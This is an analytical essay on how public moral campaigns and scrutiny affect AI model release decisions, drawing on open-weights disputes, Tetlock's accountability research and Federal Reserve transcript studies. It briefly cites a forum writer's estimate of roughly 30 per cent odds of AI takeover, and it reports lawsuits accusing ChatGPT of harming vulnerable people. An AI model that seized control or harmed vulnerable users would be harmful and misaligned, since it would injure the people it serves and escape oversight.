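People who favour restraint say that a company has no right to impose the risk of a model's misuse on strangers for the benefit of its users. Someone who downloads a model accepts whatever risk it poses to them, but someone whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using the same model never agreed to that risk and may never have heard of the developer.

The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. It calls publishing the weights of such a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a representative citizens' assembly, makes the decision.

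One objection to the argument from consent is that withholding a model also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who would have benefited from research on the model. Consent also cannot be an absolute requirement, since drivers endanger pedestrians without asking each of them. The argument is strongest when the possible harm is very large and nobody can reverse the decision, which is why campaigners direct it at open weights more than at hosted models.

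### Why weighing costs can look immoral

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a value that people hold sacred, such as a human life, against money. He calls a choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, a "tragic trade-off."

Tetlock, Orie Kristel and colleagues tested reactions to taboo and tragic trade-offs in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether a five-year-old boy would get a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another sick boy needed the same liver. The experimenters also varied the administrator's choice and whether he made it quickly or after long thought.

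Participants thought better of Robert for agonising over a choice between two boys. But when he had to choose between saving a boy and saving money, they thought worse of him the longer he took, even if he eventually paid for the transplant, because he had considered the price at all.

A developer that publishes a careful comparison of expected deaths and expected revenue could therefore cause more outrage than one that never made the comparison. That gives developers a reason to keep such calculations private, to avoid making them, or to choose their words carefully. In a 2003 review, *Thinking the Unthinkable*, Tetlock reported that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The administrator could say that the million dollars would buy equipment to save other children. This may be true, but listeners still need to know how many children, and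 they tend not to ask once they have heard the new description.

The July 24 letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that openness may be one of the best routes to safety. By that account, people can have cheaper software without giving up any safety. The letter does not estimate either effect.

Tetlock's participants, like those in the hypocrisy experiments, were judging an invented person rather than a company. Still, their reaction was not foolish. If a friend thinks hard about how much money they would need to betray you, you learn something about them, even if they decide against it. People may similarly learn something about a company from its readiness to put a price on their safety.

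The essay on open weights lays out its calculation openly. Its central estimate is that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The writer puts deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase nearer 0.33%. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the writer doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much.

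So far this is a taboo trade-off, and the argument favours not publishing. The writer then counts the lives that publication could save, since open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control. The writer puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or 1.6 billion of the about 8 billion people alive. Open weights would have to reduce those expected deaths by only one part in 16,000 to offset one year's 100,000 deaths.

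The effect is too small to measure, so the result depends almost entirely on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely. The writer thinks they make it less likely. In the comments, one reader found little sign that safety researchers had used the largest open models, and another warned that publication would give countries such as North Korea advanced abilities. The writer concluded that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but declined to campaign for publication because the deaths would be a grave harm and the gain was uncertain. Readers can dispute each step of this reasoning, which they could not do if the essay had only declared that openness is a right or that life is sacred.

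Calculations can also leave people out, and a moral complaint may get them counted. When Meta put its science model Galactica online in 2022, the researcher Willie Agnew found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice. This would barely affect an average score over thousands of scientific questions, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs information about AIDS. People who stand to be harmed are often not customers, so the developer loses no sales by ignoring them. They, or someone on their behalf, can appeal to rights and duties without first proving that their claim is worth a certain sum.

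### Seven cases compared

The four cases from 2022 and 2023 are history, and they involve models far weaker than current ones.

| Case | Demand | Moral terms | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, Meta, 2022 | Stop offering unreliable science to the public | Danger to science, misinformation, bias | Meta removed the demo but not the model | The demo worked badly |
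| GPT-4chan, Yannic Kilcher, 2022 | Condemn its deployment | Hate speech, experimenting on people without consent | Hugging Face blocked downloads | The host's own concerns |
| Llama, senators' letter, 2023 | Explain the risk assessment | Responsibility for fraud and harassment | Meta published the next version more widely | Existing plans, lessons from Galactica |
| Llama, street protest, 2023 | Stop publishing weights | Irreversible danger to everyone | Meta went on publishing | No change to explain |
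| GPT-4o, OpenAI, 2025 | Bring the model back | Loss of a companion, broken trust | OpenAI restored it for subscribers | Fear of cancellations, a faulty launch |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Publish weights | Openness as the right side of history | OpenAI postponed it twice, then published | Competition, safety tests |
| Open-weights letter, 2026 | Do not restrict open weights | Fair access, shared power | More companies signed, and no general ban followed by October | Commercial interests, earlier doubts among officials |

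### Galactica and the road to Llama

Meta advertised Galactica as a model that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. AI Business reported in *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* that critics called its output "dangerous" and predicted an era of "deep scientific fakes". Researchers writing in The Conversation asked the model about their own fields and found that it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong. They argued that anyone expert enough to spot the errors would have no use for the explanations.

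Meta took the demo offline after three days. It thanked the community for the feedback and said the models were still available to researchers. Someone determined to mass-produce fake papers could therefore still do so. Removing the demo mainly protected casual visitors who might believe what they read.

This fits the explanation that Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, gave VentureBeat a year later. She said the company had wanted to make sure people "were not misled" and had probably misjudged what they would expect of a research project. Two weeks after Galactica went offline, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also produced confident falsehoods. OpenAI had warned about them in its announcement, and ChatGPT was a huge success. The public reaction seems to have depended on expectations as well as errors, although ChatGPT was also useful for many more things.

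When Meta released Llama, its next prominent language model after Galactica, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the people who had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. He was answering critics in public and had an obvious wish to make them responsible for an unpopular rule. The backlash may have persuaded Meta to keep an existing practice, but it cannot have been the origin of the form, because Meta had already required researchers to apply for its largest OPT model in May 2022, six months before Galactica.

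About a week after Llama's release, someone posted a link to its weights on the message board 4chan, which let people get them without going through the form.

### A condemnation that came too late

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's fully open model, on years of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. He let bots running the resulting model post there thousands of times and put the model on Hugging Face. Critics objected that he had experimented on people who did not know they were talking to a machine, which university researchers normally need an ethics board's approval to do. They were in effect claiming that the 4chan users deserved protection, a concern that measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed.

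Hugging Face blocked downloads within days. Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. They acknowledged that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but thought Kilcher had not shown any.

The block came before the joint statement, so the statement cannot have caused it, though individual critics may have. The statement could still have affected what other researchers thought they could do without consequences. Kilcher continued to support openness, and in 2023 he helped lead OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot.

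### Senators and protesters at Meta's door

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leaked Llama weights. They warned of abuses such as fraud, malware and harassment, complained that Meta seemed to have done little to prevent them, and demanded an explanation of how it had assessed the risks before the release. They did not ask Meta to stop publishing models.

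Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2, which anyone who accepted its licence could download and most businesses could use commercially. It came with a long account of safety testing and a guide to responsible use. Pineau mentioned the lack of such a guide as one of the lessons of Galactica, so the senators may not have prompted this one.

In September 2023 Holly Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The protesters objected to what they called irreversible proliferation and wanted the company to stop publishing model weights. Meta released Llama 3 the following April.

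In July 2025, almost two years after the protest, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. He cited safety concerns like those of the protesters, but by then Meta was spending enormous sums on AI and had more to lose by giving the results away. In July 2026 the company signed the letter defending open weights.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a companion they confided in, and others complained that OpenAI had disrupted their work without notice. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and he soon called the sudden removal a mistake.

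Of the seven cases, this is the clearest example of users changing a release decision. OpenAI reversed a plan it had just carried out and did almost exactly what the users asked, and Altman said he was responding to them. It is less clear whether their moral language caused the change, because they could also cancel their subscriptions, and a fault on launch day had made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

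Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Attached users protested in much the same terms as before, but OpenAI removed the model in February. The result may have been different this time because fewer people used the model, because newer models had improved, or because families had by then filed lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of harming vulnerable people. Restoring a model could comfort some users and endanger others, and the people who wanted GPT-4o gone had been much less visible on the forums the previous August.

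### OpenAI's late open weights

OpenAI had also faced years of complaints that it published too little. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In March he promised an open-weight model.

He then postponed it twice. In June he said the research team had made an unexpected discovery and needed more time. In July he said the company had to run further safety tests and review high-risk areas before taking an irreversible step. OpenAI released the model on August 5.

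No campaign comparable to the GPT-4o protest had asked for either delay. The safety reason is plausible, since OpenAI's model card describes simulated attacks on the model before its release. But the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K2 on the same day that Altman announced the second delay, so outsiders could also suspect that OpenAI wanted time to improve its own model. The shared date is weak evidence for that suspicion, as it would be for a campaigner's claim of victory. Altman's original promise is just as hard to explain, because he used moral language but DeepSeek had also given him a commercial reason to say the same thing.

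### The letter of July 2026

Another Kimi model preceded the strongest campaign of 2026. On July 21, iFeng's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026) relayed an Axios report that US officials were again discussing limits on Chinese models. The letter followed three days later, with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among its first 25 signatories.

The signatories had commercial interests as well as principles. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Huxiu noted that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, had signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investors that had led its creation. The letter's advice to use cheap, specialised models wherever possible was also unwelcome to companies that sell expensive closed ones. Because the signatories' interests overlapped, their 25 signatures represented fewer than 25 independent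 judgements.

Attention turned at once to the companies missing from the list. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted on the first day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories, and Google joined over the weekend. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that the absences "quickly became the story" and led OpenAI and Google to reconsider. This is likely, though OpenAI signed so soon that it may only have been waiting for internal approval. Signing did not oblige either company to publish anything. More than 270 organisations had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

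Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, and David Sacks wrote that the entire industry except Anthropic had come out for open source. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, also accused the company of inconsistency. On July 27 Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that his company had "never advocated for a ban". He called open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said his main fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, whether or not they published it.

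Amodei did call for controls on chip exports, compulsory safety tests, and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on a competitor's outputs (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). He also disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). Masnick countered in a headline that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. How fair that is depends largely on whether a developer may still publish the weights of a model that fails a compulsory test. If not, the test bans some open models, and the two sides disagree about how many.

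### What the campaigns changed

Campaigns visibly changed decisions when they asked for one specific act that the developer could do quickly and easily. OpenAI still had GPT-4o and could restore it, and Meta could switch off a website. In both cases, the people complaining used a service the developer ran and could point to something wrong with it. In the GPT-4chan case, only the host could do anything useful, and it acted without the developer. Giving up open weights, as protesters demanded of Meta, would have been much harder because it meant ending a whole strategy, and the protesters could not affect the company's sales.

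Other demands mainly changed what companies said. Under pressure in July 2026, Anthropic stated its position more clearly but did not add its signature or release weights. OpenAI and Google changed their public stance without changing a release. Llama 2's safety documents may be another example. A better explanation is worth having if outsiders can use it, but campaigners who wanted a different decision did not get one.

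The dates alone do not show that the letter kept the US government from blacklisting Chinese open-weight developers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by October the government had not put them on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, and was turning to narrower measures such as procurement bans. But according to iFeng's report, officials had considered similar restrictions in 2025, a year before the letter, and dropped them because some feared stifling innovation. The same fear could have been enough to prevent a blacklisting this time.

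Government officials can also be the hidden cause of a developer's decision. In July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approved releases. A company that restricted a model that month might have seemed to be giving in to campaigners when it was following government instructions.

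To show that a campaign caused a change, one would want to know what the developer planned beforehand and whether it treated a similar model differently when nobody complained. Outsiders knew OpenAI's plan for GPT-4o because the company had already carried it out, but they don't know the plans for most releases. The best-known cases are also a poor sample, because they would leave out a developer that quietly cancelled a release because it expected a protest.

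## What being watched does to the quality of a decision

People who decide on a release usually expect to have to defend it, so scrutiny can affect their thinking before anyone has complained. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the many psychology experiments on whether this expectation makes people judge better or worse. They found that having to explain a judgement can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on who is asking and when.

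People think hardest and are most critical of their own ideas when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how people reached their judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask. Lerner and Tetlock suggest treating thought as an internal dialogue, in which someone who cannot predict the critic's opinion has to rehearse several objections.

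When people know what their audience thinks, they can agree with it instead of thinking the question through. Tetlock told Beck (2017) about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's opinion and return to their own once the audience has gone. Others change their opinion without noticing. People who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for reasons why they were right.

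### An experiment with four political questions

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) produced all three reactions in one experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's politics, some believed the person was consistently liberal, and some believed the person was consistently conservative.

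The researchers also had some participants write down their private thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and had others mark their opinions first.

Trained coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity". One participant scored 1 for calling the death penalty barbaric and being unable to see why anyone disagreed. Another scored 3 for feeling torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person. A third scored 5 for also working out how such considerations fit together, and supporting the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where there was no doubt about guilt.

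| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinions marked first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinions marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

(Opinions run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.)

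Participants who expected a stranger with unknown views and had time to think first wrote the most complex thoughts. Those who expected the same stranger but had already marked their opinions wrote simpler thoughts than people who expected nobody. Commitment made people defensive only when they also expected an audience, since the anonymous participants wrote much the same whether they marked their opinions before or after writing their thoughts.

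In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who knew their audience's politics shifted their own opinions towards them, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be quick and automatic. It seems that participants imagined how the other person saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the thoughts participants had listed, the shift became smaller but did not disappear. A company memo full of arguments for a launch is therefore weak evidence that its writer had those arguments before wanting to please whoever wanted the launch.

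All the participants who expected a conversation knew about it before they gave their opinions. The defensive ones got the same warning as the thoughtful ones but had no time to think before committing themselves. Early notice may therefore do little good if a decision-maker announces a position at once. In an earlier review, *Accountability*, Tetlock also distinguished people who learn before they see the evidence that they will have to explain themselves from people who learn this afterwards.

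Complex thinking can still be wrong, and the death penalty has no agreed right answer to check it against. Even the best group averaged only 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side and acknowledging two. Other experiments had a clearer standard for judging answers. Tetlock and Jae Kim found that people who expected to justify their predictions about other people's behaviour were less overconfident. But Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability magnified the "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. A reader anxious to consider everything in a 200-page safety file may give weight to details that don't matter.

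Most of this research took place in laboratories, with people who had little to lose. *Do the Right Thing* studied account managers, researchers and creative staff at advertising agencies, who acted out a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. These professionals knew their audiences well, as the staff of an AI company know their executives and customers, so their behaviour may be a better guide to a meeting about releasing a model than that of students facing a stranger.

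### Judging the method or the result

An audience can judge how people made a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). The review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes choosing between them as a recurring dilemma for managers. It reports that experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of judging the process, and criticises blind spots in their research.

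Rare disasters illustrate the argument for judging a developer's decision process rather than its results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each release carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe for a careless developer and a 0.5 per cent chance for a careful one. The chance of a clean record after ten releases is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, for the careless developer and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 per cent, for the careful one. A clean record is only about 1.16 times as likely for the careful developer, so it tells an outsider almost nothing about which kind of developer they are looking at. People judged only by results also have a reason to hide bad news or to persist with a failing plan in the hope that it works out.

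Judging the process also has a drawback, because people can follow a procedure that no longer fits. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) studied how the two kinds of accountability affect whether people in changing conditions stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them. A release committee could stick too closely by running every test on its list while ignoring a new ability that no test covers, or stray too far by waiving a safeguard because the last few launches went well.

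Results are also more useful when they arrive often. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, where forecasters soon found out whether they were right, people judged on accuracy made better forecasts than people judged on their methods. A developer can learn within days whether users have broken a model's filters or whether the model refuses harmless requests, so outsiders can reasonably judge the developer by its results on these. They would wait much longer to find out whether the developer had judged correctly if a model would help someone build a weapon, and they might never find out if it withheld the model.

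### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a test case with experienced people making real decisions. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, and 12 of them vote at any meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes. The members believed that nothing from the tapes was kept afterwards.

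In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most of its policymakers discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts of their meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve agreed to release the old transcripts after a delay of five years, and later did the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read it.

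Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made this comparison for the years 1989 to 1997. Their data covered 72 meetings, according to Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and then the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member disagreed with Greenspan aloud. Members were less likely to do so after 1993, even after the researchers accounted for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. In an earlier version of the work, Meade and Stasavage had found that members also became more reluctant to disagree aloud about the committee's signals on future policy.

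Members might have voiced less disagreement because the economy gave them less to disagree about, so Meade and Stasavage also looked at the votes. The Federal Reserve had always published these, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected them. The rate of dissenting votes did not change. This supports the explanation that members were holding back, but only weakly, because they rarely voted against Greenspan in either period. Meade and Stasavage also looked for a more specific sign of holding back, which was whether members still objected aloud and then voted yes. Members did this less often after 1993, as one would expect if they did not want the public to read about the inconsistency.

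### Better preparation and less argument

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017; journal version 2018) also looked for a benefit. Economists distinguish two effects of being watched on people who care about their careers. The discipline effect makes them work harder, and the conformity effect makes them avoid standing out.

The researchers could look for the two effects separately because the committee's meetings had two parts. Members first discussed the state of the economy, having prepared for several weeks. They then discussed what to do about interest rates, when they had to react to Greenspan's proposal. Discipline should appear mainly in the first discussion and conformity in the second.

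Hansen and colleagues counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. In the second discussion, members on average spoke 30 per cent more words after 1993 and used 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. It sounds as though members were reading out prepared remarks, much as Greenspan had feared.

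But other things also changed in those years, including the economy and the way economists talked about monetary policy. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. A newcomer has more of a reputation to make, so publication should affect newcomers more. Their equation was:

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η*E*ᵢₜ + φ(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here *y* is a feature of what member *i* said at meeting *t*, such as how many numbers it contained. The term α accounts for the member's own habits, δ accounts for anything that affected everyone at that meeting, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *E* is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and η is the usual effect of one more year. *T* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so φ measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed once members expected publication. For numbers used in the first discussion,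 φ was −0.21, so a newcomer's use of numbers rose by 20 × 0.21, or about 4 per meeting (roughly half the earlier average), relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience.

| What changed for newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years | Discussion | Change, as a share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | Economy | +48% |
| Time spent on data | Economy | +24% |
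| Statements made | Interest rates | −34% |
| Questions asked | Interest rates | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Interest rates | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the first discussion and a narrower range in the second. This fits both effects, since they had prepared more but argued less about what their research implied.

As a check, the researchers reran the analysis on the earlier meetings as if the change had happened in October 1990. Almost none of the results were statistically significant, but the estimate for the use of numbers in the first discussion was 47.5 per cent, nearly as large as the real one. The researchers attributed this to noise. Even so, it makes the increased use of numbers less convincing on its own than the drop in questions and statements, for which the false date gave much smaller estimates.

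Members could also have started making their arguments outside the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the governors individually beforehand, and those conversations were not recorded. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances for private talks. When Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors from the analysis, the main results became stronger, so private talks in Washington probably do not explain them.

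To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by whether others later spent more time on the topics that member had raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence, including their influence over Greenspan at the next meeting, rose by between 1.6 and 12.4 per cent, depending on the method of comparison. The researchers inferred that the newcomers' better information outweighed their reluctance to disagree. That is plausible, but people can also take up a colleague's topic because it is safe to discuss in public. The researchers also did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

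### Whether the committee was right more often

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy in meetings from 1970 to 2008. In their mathematical model, the right policy is to stimulate the economy in a recession and restrain it in a boom. They compared behaviour before and after 1993 to separate the effects of a member's information, policy preferences and concern for reputation.

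They too found less dissent after the change, but they estimated that members were more likely overall to make the right recommendation when the public could eventually read what they had said. The main reason was that members suppressed their own policy biases to look competent and unbiased. For instance, a governor who always favoured low rates would have had to sound less predictable.

Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse decisions, because some of the lost disagreement may have come from bias. But the estimates depend on a model that reduces a complicated choice to two options, and the right option has to be inferred. Iaryczower and colleagues also estimated that conformity rose among governors and fell among regional presidents. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Hansen and colleagues, which grew stronger without the governors, although they compared newcomers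 with veterans and did not measure the average president.

By these estimates, openness improved recommendations in recessions and made them worse in booms. The overall gain matters most to someone who thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and few people would say that of wrongly releasing an AI model and wrongly withholding one. If scrutiny led developers to make the right decision more often but also to release more of the dangerous models, the higher success rate would not be very reassuring.

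### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

The Federal Reserve's transcripts have many expert readers, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with experts who have to satisfy the general public. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* builds on a complaint in the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know the public will read everything they write "may massage the truth". Head teachers, for example, may write references so bland that an employer learns nothing from them.

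In the mildest case, experts make the decision they would have made anyway and invent a different reason for the public. Nguyen thinks scrutiny can also change the decision itself. Experts often have good reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must justify everything to people without it, they may stop doing things they cannot explain, even when those things are right. He makes a similar argument about communities whose shared experience makes them sensitive to things outsiders miss.

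Inventing a reason misleads the public but doesn't change the decision, whereas experts who avoid an option they can't explain may make a worse decision. Their explanation of it may still be true, so anyone checking the explanation would find nothing wrong.

A tester who has spent weeks with a model may feel that it is unusually good at manipulating people but have no test score to support this. Trying out GPT-2 alarmed OpenAI's staff in a similar way. A committee that can act only on reasons it can defend in public might ignore the tester's concern and release the model. It might also withhold a model that its security specialists think is safe, because their judgment would sound weak next to a frightening demonstration.

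Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, so he does not argue for secrecy. He thinks people need both trust and transparency but cannot have all they want of each. A developer's unexplained feeling about a release can come from skill, but it can also come from holding shares in the company.

The political theorist Jon Elster argued that publicity forces speakers to offer impartial reasons, because they cannot easily defend a proposal to an audience by citing their own interests. He called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. Even insincere reasons can change what speakers do if the speakers are later held to what they said. A company that defends open weights on the ground that small firms deserve access to AI will find it awkward to add a licence that excludes small firms. An executive who only wanted revenue might drop that licence to avoid embarrassment.

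Evidence from the Federal Reserve supports Elster's argument, since members seem to have restrained their biases because they wanted to look impartial. The 1989 experiment suggests a limit to this effect. Participants considered more sides of the question when they faced someone whose politics they didn't know, but when they knew the person was liberal or conservative, they moved towards that person's views. An audience that already wants one answer may therefore get a partisan reason in impartial language. The effect Elster describes should be strongest when the audience is mixed, or when critics can hold a speaker to the same principle in a later case.

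The same evidence is less decisive about Nguyen's argument. Members of the Federal Reserve committee did turn to numbers and prepared remarks, which are easier to defend than a half-formed thought. But newcomers also gained influence over colleagues who understood the subject, which would be surprising if the numbers had been merely for show. Many readers of the transcripts are economists, so the case hardly tests what happens when experts answer to people who cannot follow their reasoning. In a better test, experts would decide the same cases with and without a lay audience, and other experts would judge both the decisions and the reasons.

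### What to expect from a release committee

Nine people at a hypothetical AI company must decide whether to publish a model's weights, offer the model through an API, or keep it internal.

If the people deciding whether to release a model expect questions from security researchers, customers and legislators who disagree with one another, they have reason to look for objections on every side when they read the test results. But if the chief executive has already promised a launch date, they know the opinion of the audience that matters most to their careers, and they will probably drift towards it. In a company known for caution, the expected answer may be to withhold the model, and they would then drift towards withholding it.

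Next, each member writes an assessment. Knowing that outsiders may read it should encourage members to prepare better and use more data, as it did in the first part of the Federal Reserve's meetings. It may also discourage the tester from mentioning a worry that isn't quantified.

If the head of the company speaks first in a meeting, as Greenspan did, junior staff are the most likely to keep quiet, and a verbatim record would make this worse. Transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee's meetings stayed private for five years, while an AI company's internal messages can reach a journalist the same week. Fear of exposure might therefore silence people more at an AI company, though a leak is only a possibility and publication of the transcripts was almost certain.

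The committee may find that any choice will anger someone. Green (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, examined two ways people deal with such conflicts. They can avoid the decision by passing it to somebody else, putting it off or leaving, or they can put effort into a complex compromise. Postponing a release could be avoidance, but it could also give the company time for a test it needs. OpenAI's plan to release Astra broadly while limiting its strongest hacking abilities looks more like a compromise, whatever led to it.

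Once a committee has announced its decision, its members are more likely to respond to questions by defending the decision than by reconsidering it. Members who have publicly called a model dangerous may be slow to accept evidence that it is harmless. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Harsh criticism of a release could similarly lead a company to spend more on defending a weak safeguard when it should replace it.

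The experiments and transcript studies described here involved students, advertising staff and central bankers, so applying their findings to AI developers is a prediction. AI developers differ from these groups in ways that could matter. They compete with other companies, they often own shares in their employer, and some believe that a wrong decision could kill millions of people. Such high stakes might make them think carefully even with no audience, or might make them more determined to defend what they have done.

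Researchers could test some of this by giving employees of several AI companies the same file on an invented model, with a serious mistake hidden in the safety results. Some employees would expect to explain their decision to outside specialists whose views they don't know, some to an executive who wants to launch, and some to nobody. Half of each group would state a preference before reading the file. The researchers could then count how many found the mistake and how many changed their minds because of it. They could repeat the experiment with a mistake that made a safe model look dangerous, to see whether an audience makes people better at noticing errors or only more inclined to withhold models.

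## What a developer's public explanation must contain to be checked

Outsiders rarely see how a developer reached a release decision, so they have to judge it by what the developer publishes. If a company writes only that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, outsiders cannot check its reasoning because it has not shown any. A checkable explanation must name a particular harm, compare what would happen with and without the release, and give enough evidence for each estimate that someone could show it to be wrong.

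### The marginal-risk method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for making this comparison for open weights, based on threat modelling in computer security. An invented case, with invented numbers, shows how the steps fit together. A developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at business correspondence. The model can also study a small company's website and write a convincing fake invoice from one of the company's suppliers.

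The developer must first identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For example, the explanation could say that criminal gangs with little technical skill would run the model on rented processors and email fake invoices to small companies in one country. "Fraud" alone would be too vague to check.

The next two steps are to estimate the existing risk and the existing defences, both without the new release. Gangs already send a million tailored fake invoices a year, some of them written with older models. Email filters stop 90 per cent, and companies pay 2 per cent of those that arrive, at $10,000 each. The yearly loss is:

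1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $20 million

The fourth step is the marginal risk. Suppose the new model makes fake invoices cheaper to write and more convincing, so gangs send 1.3 million and companies pay 3 per cent of those that arrive. The loss rises from $20 million to $39 million, so the release is responsible for $19 million. A critic who cited the full $39 million would be blaming the release for fraud that already happens, but a developer who replied that invoice fraud is nothing new would be hiding that losses had nearly doubled.

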